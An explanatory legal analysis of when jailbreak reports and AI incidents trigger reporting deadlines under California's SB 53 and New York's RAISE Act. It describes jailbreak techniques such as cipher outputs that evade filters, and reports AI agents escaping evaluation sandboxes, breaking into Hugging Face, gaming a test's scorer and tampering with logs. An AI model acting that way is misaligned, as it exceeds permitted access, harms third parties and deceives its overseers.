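# When an outside jailbreak report starts a developer's reporting deadline under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

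## The two laws, their reporting deadlines and how outside reports reach a developer

California and New York each have a law that requires developers of the largest AI models to report certain grave events to the state within a fixed time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The term for these events in both laws is "critical safety incident". Neither law's reporting section has a rule for when a developer first learns of a possible incident from someone outside the company.

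Suppose an outside researcher emails an AI company's security team at 6 p.m. on Friday 8 January 2027. The email contains a short text that anyone can paste ahead of a question to make the company's newest model answer a wide range of requests about biological weapons that it would normally refuse. The researcher attaches transcripts. An engineer tries the text and finds that it works. Nobody at the company knows of any harm to anyone. The company now has to decide whether a legal deadline has begun and, if so, whether it began when the email arrived, when someone read it, or when the engineer repeated the result.

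### Jailbreaks and the routes by which reports arrive

The researcher has found a way around the model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They may also add a separate filter that reads what the user types and what the model writes, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. A jailbreak, or safeguard bypass, is an input or technique that gets the model to give dangerous help despite these measures. It might be a fictional frame, a request in code, or a long conversation that approaches the forbidden subject in harmless-looking steps. Many jailbreaks work only on some questions, but a universal jailbreak, like the one in the email, defeats the safeguards across many dangerous requests. Even then, the model's answers may be wrong or useless, and it can take a specialist to tell.

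The simplest route for an outside report is a security inbox, an email address or web form that a company publishes for people who find flaws. Anyone can write to it, so staff have to triage the messages, sorting them by credibility and seriousness before anyone tests a claim. Both laws require some public channel. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and section 1421 of the New York law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires that report to include a mechanism for "a natural person" to communicate with the company. SB 53 has the same requirement, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a side-by-side table from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The provision sets no deadline for the company to read the messages.

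In a bug bounty, the company pays outsiders for reporting flaws that meet its published conditions. Some companies hire another firm to sort the reports first, so a contractor may know about a jailbreak before any employee does.

Developers also invite outside specialists to attack their models, often before release, a practice known as red-teaming. These specialists usually report their findings in enough detail for the developer to repeat the attack. Both laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out the company's plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. They would have access comparable to that of its internal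 risk teams, and their tasks would include reporting incidents. Embedded evaluators would be outsiders only in a formal sense, and it would be hard for the company to maintain that it had not heard what they found. Outside evaluators take a risk when they speak up. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation.

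Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are another source, and a developer would struggle to dismiss their findings as unreliable. Some researchers instead post a jailbreak on social media without telling the company, so thousands of people may know of it before the developer does.

### The deadlines

Section 22757.13(c) of California's Business and Professions Code requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident pertaining to one of its frontier models "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". The legal research site CounselStack reproduces the section in full. Only four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, and three of them require that harm has already happened.

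Section 1422(3) of New York's General Business Law gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026). The period starts with either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or the developer's "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Under the second trigger, the period can start before the developer has confirmed an incident.

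Both laws also set a shorter deadline for emergencies, in almost the same words. A developer that discovers that an incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York still requires the developer to send the ordinary report to the state office within 72 hours.

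| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Trigger | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
| Ordinary report goes to | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services (DIGIT) |
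| Urgent deadline | 24 hours, if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The same |
| Urgent notice goes to | An appropriate authority, such as the police | The same |

New York's RAISE Act uses "reasonable belief" only in its 72-hour rule. Its 24-hour rule, like both of California's deadlines, depends on what the developer "discovers".

In the researcher's case, the deadlines depend on whether time runs from the arrival of the email or from the engineer's confirmation. Assuming the jailbreak is a reportable incident, if time ran from the email's arrival, the New York report would be due by six o'clock on Monday 11 January and the California report by Saturday 23 January. If time ran from confirmation, and the engineer took until the following Wednesday evening, the deadlines would be Saturday 16 January and Thursday 28 January. The five days of checking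 are a third of California's period and longer than all of New York's, so under a receipt rule the New York deadline would pass before the developer knew whether the claim was true.

### What a report contains and who receives it

Both states require the same short report. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or describe a remedy, and it may amend the report if it learns more later, so filing early with incomplete information takes fairly little work. Giving the reasons is harder when the report comes from outside, because the developer has to commit to a legal view of why the event qualifies. A developer that knows only that a stranger has sent it a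 working jailbreak would have trouble giving those reasons or the date of the incident.

In California, the reports go to Cal OES, the state's emergency management office. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal that takes reports from developers and the public. New York's recipient, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is newer and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday, 2026). It opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and will also oversee incident reports.

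Both states exempt these filings from their public records laws. Each office will publish only an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. So although SB 53 has been in force for most of a year, there are still no official figures on how often developers have reported or what they have treated as an incident.

The rules may also change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to triage incident information among the design choices California still faces. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets them out alongside proposals for mandatory standards and emergency shutdown powers. These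 are all proposals, and the 15-day rule has not changed. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version, much closer to California's law, in March 2026. The rewritten version kept the 72-hour deadline, which Wiley Rein's lawyers single out as a marked departure from the California model. DIGIT can also write regulations, including further reporting requirements.

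Illinois became the third state to adopt this scheme when it enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four kinds of incident and gives a 72-hour deadline that starts once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same required contents for a report. How the definition of an incident applies to jailbreaks will therefore probably matter in all three states.

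Law firms differ on when the Illinois reporting duty starts. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, with those on safety frameworks and independent audits following later. A sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as delaying incident reports until 2028 as well. The 2027 date seems the better reading because the later provisions concern frameworks and audits, but a developer would want to check the statute.

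### Which developers and models the laws cover

These deadlines apply only if the report concerns a frontier model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it through updates.

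A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. If its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer, which has extra duties and can be fined. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report incidents. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which hardly limits its application to widely available chatbots. It also exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. Neither law's reporting section limits the duty to publicly released models, so a red-teamer's finding about an unreleased model can fall under it.

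The test applies to the model as well as to the company. A developer with one model above 10^26 operations and five below it is a frontier developer, but it has to report only incidents that pertain to the model above the threshold. For the other five, California's law encourages reports but doesn't require them, and New York's has no equivalent provision. A researcher who reports a jailbreak often can't tell whether the model is above the threshold, because companies rarely publish their training compute.

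In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released internal data on the company's model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations, which puts them below the line. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, added that these included some of the models that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less. The figure counts reinforcement learning and other late-stage training, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. The statutes count late-stage training too. On these numbers, a working universal jailbreak of most of the year's Claude models could not have started a mandatory deadline in California,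 however serious its consequences.

McCandlish also said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, which would bring more Claude models under the law.

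California's legislators anticipated part of the problem. One of SB 53's findings is that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The legislators did not foresee that more efficient training would put frontier models from one of the largest companies below the threshold.

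Much less is public about other developers. The big laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not know its rivals' figures, though it believes that it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, a larger share of their models than of Anthropic's may be above the threshold. Outside estimates are a poor substitute for disclosed figures. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations. Since the disclosure, Nesov thinks that several Opus models were probably below 10^26, while the larger Mythos and Fable models may well be above it. Registration in New York will help a little, because DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed with it. The list will show which companies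 regard themselves as covered, but not which of their models are.

### Two questions about any outside report

If a report concerns a covered model, the developer has to answer two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the outsider has described a critical safety incident. The second is whether the developer has discovered the incident or, in New York, learned enough to reasonably believe that it has happened.

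The engineer has watched the jailbreak in the Friday email work, so the facts are hardly in doubt. The doubt is about whether a broken safeguard with no known victim fits the definition. More checking wouldn't settle that, because the answer depends on what the legislatures meant by an incident. A stranger might instead write that a terrorist group used the model's expert advice to make a nerve agent, and that sixty people are in hospital with serious injuries. If the report is true, the event clearly fits the definition, because catastrophic risk in both laws covers a model's material contribution, through expert-level help with a chemical weapon, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. But the developer has only the stranger's word for it, so the dispute would be over the day, or in New York the hour, at which the company knew enough.

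## The view that a safeguard bypass alone starts no deadline

Deadlines under both laws run from events, but a jailbreak report normally describes a weakness. The engineer in the Friday example could confirm the bypass within an hour and understand how serious it is. On the narrow view, the company would still have nothing to file, because no incident listed in the statutes has happened.

The list is closed, and California, New York and Illinois all use the same one. In the California section that CounselStack reproduces, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

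- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), if death or bodily injury results;
- harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a loss of control over a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

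No item on the list mentions safeguards, and the list has no catch-all for similar events. The legislatures dealt with safeguards elsewhere. In the New York State Senate's text, section 1421 requires large developers to publish how they apply mitigations, and section 1427 penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. Section 1421 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knows of a universal jailbreak would be unwise to keep telling the public that its safeguards hold. A defender of the narrow view can accept that a jailbreak has legal consequences and still deny that it starts the 72-hour or 15-day deadline.

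### Stolen or altered weights

The jailbreak in the Friday email does not touch the model's weights. The user enters prompts through the same interface as every other customer and gets answers from the model the developer released.

A harder case is a hosted fine-tuning service, where customers pay to train a copy of the model further on their own examples. Someone who uses the service to train away the model's refusals, against the terms of use, has arguably made an unauthorised modification of the weights. Even then, as with theft of the weights, there is no incident until someone dies or is hurt. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis on the Institute for Law & AI's site, recommends that developers report stolen models even where no harm has followed, because the present laws don't require it. If a developer doesn't have to report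 the theft of a whole model when no harm has followed, it is hard to read the same item as covering a prompt that bypasses a safeguard.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk, in both laws, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. New York's section 1423 adds that a fall in the value of shares doesn't count towards the billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

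- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

The law firm O'Melveny describes catastrophic risks as a narrow set. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions falls within that set's subject matter and may be good evidence that a catastrophic risk exists. But the second kind of incident requires harm that results when such a risk materialises. Even if the risk materialises as soon as the model outputs expert instructions, transcripts on a researcher's laptop don't meet this requirement because they haven't harmed anyone.

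The definition also leaves out risk from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. If the researcher's transcripts repeat what is in textbooks and journal articles, the developer can argue that they show no catastrophic risk. It can't make that argument by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers, because other foundation models don't count as sources. The exclusion also may not cover extended help with working out why a synthesis keeps failing, because such help is closer to tutoring than to information and a library has no equivalent.

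For hacking, the difficulty is the phrase "no meaningful human oversight". A criminal who jailbreaks a model and then directs it against a bank is a human supervising the conduct. For example, at a California hearing on 10 August, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model in an espionage campaign against 30 organisations (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The AI did about 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

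Neither law defines how to measure "meaningful" oversight or whose oversight counts, so it is unclear whether the remaining 10 to 20 per cent qualifies. If the attacker's oversight counts, an attack is less likely to meet the definition the more closely a person directs it. That is an odd result for public safety, but it follows from the wording. The weapons item has no oversight condition, so the Friday jailbreak avoids this problem.

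### How much harm the second kind requires

Lawyers can read "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" in two ways. On the stricter reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, so a developer has nothing to report under this item until more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or the damage passes $1 billion. The wording favours this reading, since both laws define the risk by that outcome. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, used the same figures at the August hearing when she described the conditions under which a company would have to report. Arnold and Llerena also treat these figures as the upper end of the harm that the list requires. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, although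 that passage is about the risk, not the incident.

On the looser reading, any harm is enough if it results from a catastrophic risk. Suppose a group uses a jailbroken model's expert help to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, but the agent disperses badly and injures only twelve people. Mass casualties were foreseeable, the model gave the kind of help the definition lists, and people were harmed. The item sets no threshold for "harm". The items on either side of it require only one bodily injury, and it would be strange if a developer had to report one broken arm after a loss of control but did not have to report twelve poisonings.

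A fair reply is that the drafters used the phrase "death or bodily injury" in the neighbouring items but not here. The stricter reading seems to fit the wording better, though the looser one seems closer to the law's purpose. Neither state has published guidance that settles the question. The choice makes no difference for a bare jailbreak, because both readings require actual harm, but it matters a great deal for a report of a small or failed attack.

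### Loss of control

Neither law defines loss of control. A developer whose safeguards have failed has, in one sense, lost control of what its model writes, but the user still has control because the model is doing what the user wants. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that the term has both technical and legal meanings. The factors he mentioned included whether a model is working towards the objective people gave it and whether humans could contain its actions. A jailbroken chatbot is following its user's objective, and the developer can close that user's account.

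The looser sense would matter only if a jailbreak led to an injury. This item requires just one, so the bypass would become a reportable incident if a user burned a hand following the jailbroken model's instructions. That seems far from what the legislatures intended. It would also make the 50-casualty figure nearly pointless, since almost any harm from a jailbreak would already count as a loss of control.

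### Deception of the developer

Only the fourth kind requires no injury, so it is the only one that could realistically cover a jailbreak alone. Its first condition is that the model use deceptive techniques against its developer. A typical jailbreak doesn't meet this condition because the user deceives the model, for instance by passing off a forbidden request as fiction.

Some jailbreaks blur the distinction, such as when a user tells the model to write its answer in a cipher so that the developer's output filter doesn't recognise the content. The model then disguises its own output in a way that defeats the developer's monitoring, and the definition doesn't require the model to act on its own initiative. A developer would answer that the user devised the trick and the model merely followed instructions. That is probably right, but a report of this sort deserves a closer look than one about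 a role-playing prompt.

The definition excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it isn't limited to the developer's own evaluations. If an outside red team sets out to make a model deceive its developer and succeeds, the exclusion probably applies. The same reasoning would cover embedded evaluators and government testers. It is less clear that a hobbyist experimenting on the public chatbot is conducting an "evaluation". The exclusion covers only the behaviour that the evaluation was designed to elicit. If a red-teamer testing for biological weapons advice notices that the model is falsifying its activity logs, the developer can't rely on the exclusion.

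Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The laws don't specify the baseline, which could be the previous model, the developer's last assessment or a world without the model. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could come closer to meeting this condition than any of the others. But a developer has to report only if all the conditions are met, so even a striking demonstration of risk isn't enough if the model didn't use deception.

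### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first public test of these definitions came in July 2026, with a break-in by AI models that involved no jailbreak. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It ran the models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no direct internet access. The models got out through flaws in Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and then broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

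Hugging Face found the intrusion first. On 16 July, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had got into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend, and that the company had informed law enforcement. It didn't know which model was behind the attack, but named a jailbroken commercial model as one possibility.

The dates below are from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, which describes warning signs inside the company from May onwards.

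| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time an internal team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads responders to a compromise of Artifactory at administrator level, and OpenAI takes the server offline |
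| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a new flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its research systems |
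| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

OpenAI therefore read a public account of the break-in four days before it connected the event with its own models. Stolen credentials that both companies had found finally linked the two investigations. OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first disclosure, and it later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Which of those signals amounted to discovery matters only if the event was a critical safety incident. If it was, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report to Cal OES was due by 4 August.

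### What Cal OES said about the threshold

At the hearing on 10 August, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", as Bauer-Kahan had mentioned earlier. He had already told the committee that the state knew of the incidents through voluntary disclosures rather than through any reporting obligation.

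Snow did not say which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan had earlier said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, which sounds like a reference to computing power. Bauer-Kahan had also said that a loss of control was reportable only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, which is stricter than the statute's requirement of one injury. After Snow's answer, Bauer-Kahan listed the thresholds for spending, casualties and damage, along with what appears in the transcript as the "flat threshold", presumably the FLOP threshold for computing operations. If Snow meant the computing threshold, his answer does not address what counts as an incident.

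A later statement suggests that he meant the definition. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to have AI companies report every cybersecurity incident they are involved in. This supports the narrow view, but an answer at a hearing and a comment to a reporter carry much less weight than a written, reasoned decision. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers file their reports, links to the text of the law but gives no guidance on the threshold. Snow also told the committee that the office was still evaluating the thresholds. In any case, the attorney general enforces the law, not Cal OES.

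### The argument element by element

Arnold and Llerena had published a fuller argument in July. They set aside the three kinds of incident that require harm and asked whether the break-in qualified as the fourth.

Arnold and Llerena thought the models might qualify as deceptive, since they had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. But the models might also have been using every available means to solve a task, and nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the condition on evaluations was arguably met, because ExploitGym measures hacking ability in a controlled setting and nobody designed it to elicit an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety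 evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading is stronger, because the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only where the evaluation aims at the deceptive behaviour itself.

They thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. The break-in caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, far less than the mass harm in the definition. They concluded that the laws arguably did not require a report.

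The evidence on deception has become much stronger since then. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's August report described agents trying to conceal their behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, presented the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings for Redwood Research, wrote that agents had worked for days to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats and had tried to tamper with logs. Falsifying logs is a very clear case of subverting a developer's monitoring. Cal OES had answered the Assembly sixteen days before any of this was published.

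The dispute is now about catastrophic risk, and on that point the case for reporting is stronger than Arnold and Llerena allowed. The definition covers cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight, and Snow himself told the Assembly that no human had directed the intrusions. The remaining judgement is whether a break-in in which one company lost some data and had a difficult fortnight shows a materially higher chance of one that costs a billion dollars. Reasonable people could answer either way, and Cal OES has not published its reasoning.

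Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has opened an investigation into OpenAI over the hack. This doesn't imply that he thinks the company broke the reporting rule, because he has several grounds for investigating that don't depend on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico story, says he is watching the industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. It also mentions the agreement, containing security commitments, under which his office cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

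### The cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Guru told the Assembly that Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude got into the systems of real organisations. An outside firm that ran the tests had left an internet connection open, although according to the prompt the model had no internet access. The organisations' names were very similar to those of the fictional targets in the test. Guru added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, which would put that case outside SB 53 regardless of what the model did.

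Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the models in the four cases had acted recklessly but had not tried to conceal anything. Because the four cases involved no deception or injury, they don't fit the list. UK government testers reported a further case, which that assessment doesn't cover. Even though that report came from outsiders, someone would still have to show an injury or deception of the developer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Meta disclosed a similar breakout, and none of those at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta triggered California's law.

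### From break-ins to jailbreaks

For the three kinds of incident that require harm, if the Hugging Face intrusion, a real break-in with a real victim, was not reportable, then a jailbreak with no victim is not reportable either. A bypass that nobody has used to hurt anyone is further from meeting those definitions than the intrusion was.

The reasoning doesn't carry over to the fourth kind, because the two events fall short on different requirements. The models at Hugging Face engaged in deception, but it may not have demonstrated enough catastrophic risk. The Friday jailbreak involved no deception by the model, though the risk may be clear. Cal OES's position on the break-in is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a jailbreak in which the model disguised its output from the developer's filter. That position also doesn't bind DIGIT, which will apply the same words in New York.

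A safeguard bypass at Anthropic is a closer comparison. Guru told the Assembly that someone had found a way around one of the company's layers of safeguards in June, and that when this happens "we fix it and we publish it". Nobody at the hearing suggested that Anthropic should have sent a report to Cal OES, but this is weak evidence that none was required, because the hearing was about cybersecurity and the remark was brief. Anthropic may also have filed a report, since Cal OES keeps reports confidential. Still, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Guru told the legislators who oversee this area about a safeguard bypass and presented it as something to fix and publish.

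Several people who accept the narrow reading dislike it. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report more events before mass harm occurs, and earlier and pending bills contain wider definitions. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are being trained or evaluated (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Fortune). These proposals would change the list of reportable events, and on the whole they support the view that a bare safeguard bypass isn't on it now.

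### Outside reports that would describe an incident

An outside report does describe an incident when it contains evidence of qualifying harm, whether or not a jailbreak played a part. For example, a police force might send the developer a suspect's chat logs after a chemical attack. If the logs show expert-level help from the model and more than 50 people are seriously injured, the event is a critical safety incident under either reading of the second kind of incident. If ten people are injured, it qualifies only under the looser reading.

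Other reports could qualify with a single death or injury. A factory operator might report that an AI agent ignored repeated commands to stop and that a machine then crushed a worker's hand, which looks like loss of control causing bodily injury. A security firm might trace a death to someone's use of stolen weights. The fourth kind of incident doesn't require anyone to be hurt. A customer could send records showing that, during ordinary work, the model falsified its logs to hide an attempted cyberattack from the developer. The developer would still have to judge whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

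In the weapons case, the model must also have made a material contribution. A hospital that reports sixty poisonings and mentions that the attacker "used AI" has documented the harm but not the model's contribution to it. Similarly, in July Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events from the attack but didn't know whose model had carried it out. The researcher in the Friday example can identify the model but knows of no victim. A developer might have to connect two such reports itself, for instance by searching its usage logs for the jailbreak text and finding that a suspect in the poisonings had pasted it in weeks earlier.

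## The view that safeguard failures should be reported before anyone is hurt

Supporters of a wider reporting duty want developers to report a jailbreak to the state once an engineer has confirmed the researcher's finding. If a developer waits until it can match the jailbreak in its logs to a suspect in a poisoning, the victims will already be in hospital. Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would probably have required the earlier report, but California's governor vetoed his state's bill in 2024, and New York replaced the relevant wording before its law took effect.

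### Reasons for reporting early

After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, how the state should regulate the largest models. In June 2025 the group recommended a system for reporting adverse events. It noted that such systems in other fields collect reports of injuries and malfunctions, and also of "near misses, and other unforeseen hazards". The passage appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing on 16 July. A universal jailbreak that a researcher finds before a terrorist does is a near miss in much the same sense.

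Events that kill more than 50 people should be very rare. If developers report only after such an event, the state may receive nothing for years and then learn of the problem too late to prevent the deaths. Safeguards fail more often. Reports of those failures could show that one technique works against several companies' models, which no single company is well placed to see. They would also let someone outside the company ask whether the fix works.

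The July analysis describes a similar purpose for the reporting system, in which "potential harms are identified and mitigated before escalating into catastrophes". The same sentence appears in the analysis for the final committee hearing in September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By then, most of the incidents on the list required actual harm. A court might use the sentence to resolve an ambiguity in the definition, but could hardly use it to add a kind of incident that the legislature left out.

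### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047 would have required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident". Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), this was an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" by any of these means:

- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
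- "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls", including controls that limit the ability to modify the model;
- unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes by an AI under limited human supervision, and other comparably serious harms. The developer would have had to report a failure of controls that made critical harm more likely, even if no harm had occurred. It would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, from when it learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

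Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models and applied strict standards to them whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The long extract from the veto message in the committee's September analysis contains no criticism of the incident definition. Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

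### The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act by 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi quoted the bill's definition of a "safety incident". The term covered any known critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and four other kinds of event if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

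Those four items were almost the same as California's. One covered the critical failure of "any technical or administrative controls". The item on unauthorised use was broader than SB 1047's, because it didn't require the user to be causing or enabling critical harm.

Legislators had already narrowed other parts of the bill by then. An earlier version on the New York State Senate site attributed harm by a human attacker to the developer if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed required that those activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the attacker's conduct be reasonably foreseeable, and that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A jailbreak for biological weapons would often meet these conditions, since developers foresee this kind of misuse and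 build refusals and filters to prevent it.

### Two jailbreaks under the earlier wording

Suppose the engineer repeats the Friday jailbreak and a biologist confirms that the answers would help someone make a weapon. Trained refusals and output filters are technical controls in the ordinary sense. If one pasted text defeats them across a wide range of dangerous requests, that looks like a critical failure. Anyone with access to the model could check the evidence, which consists of the transcripts and the engineer's test. Under New York's June 2025 wording, the developer would very probably have had to report the failure.

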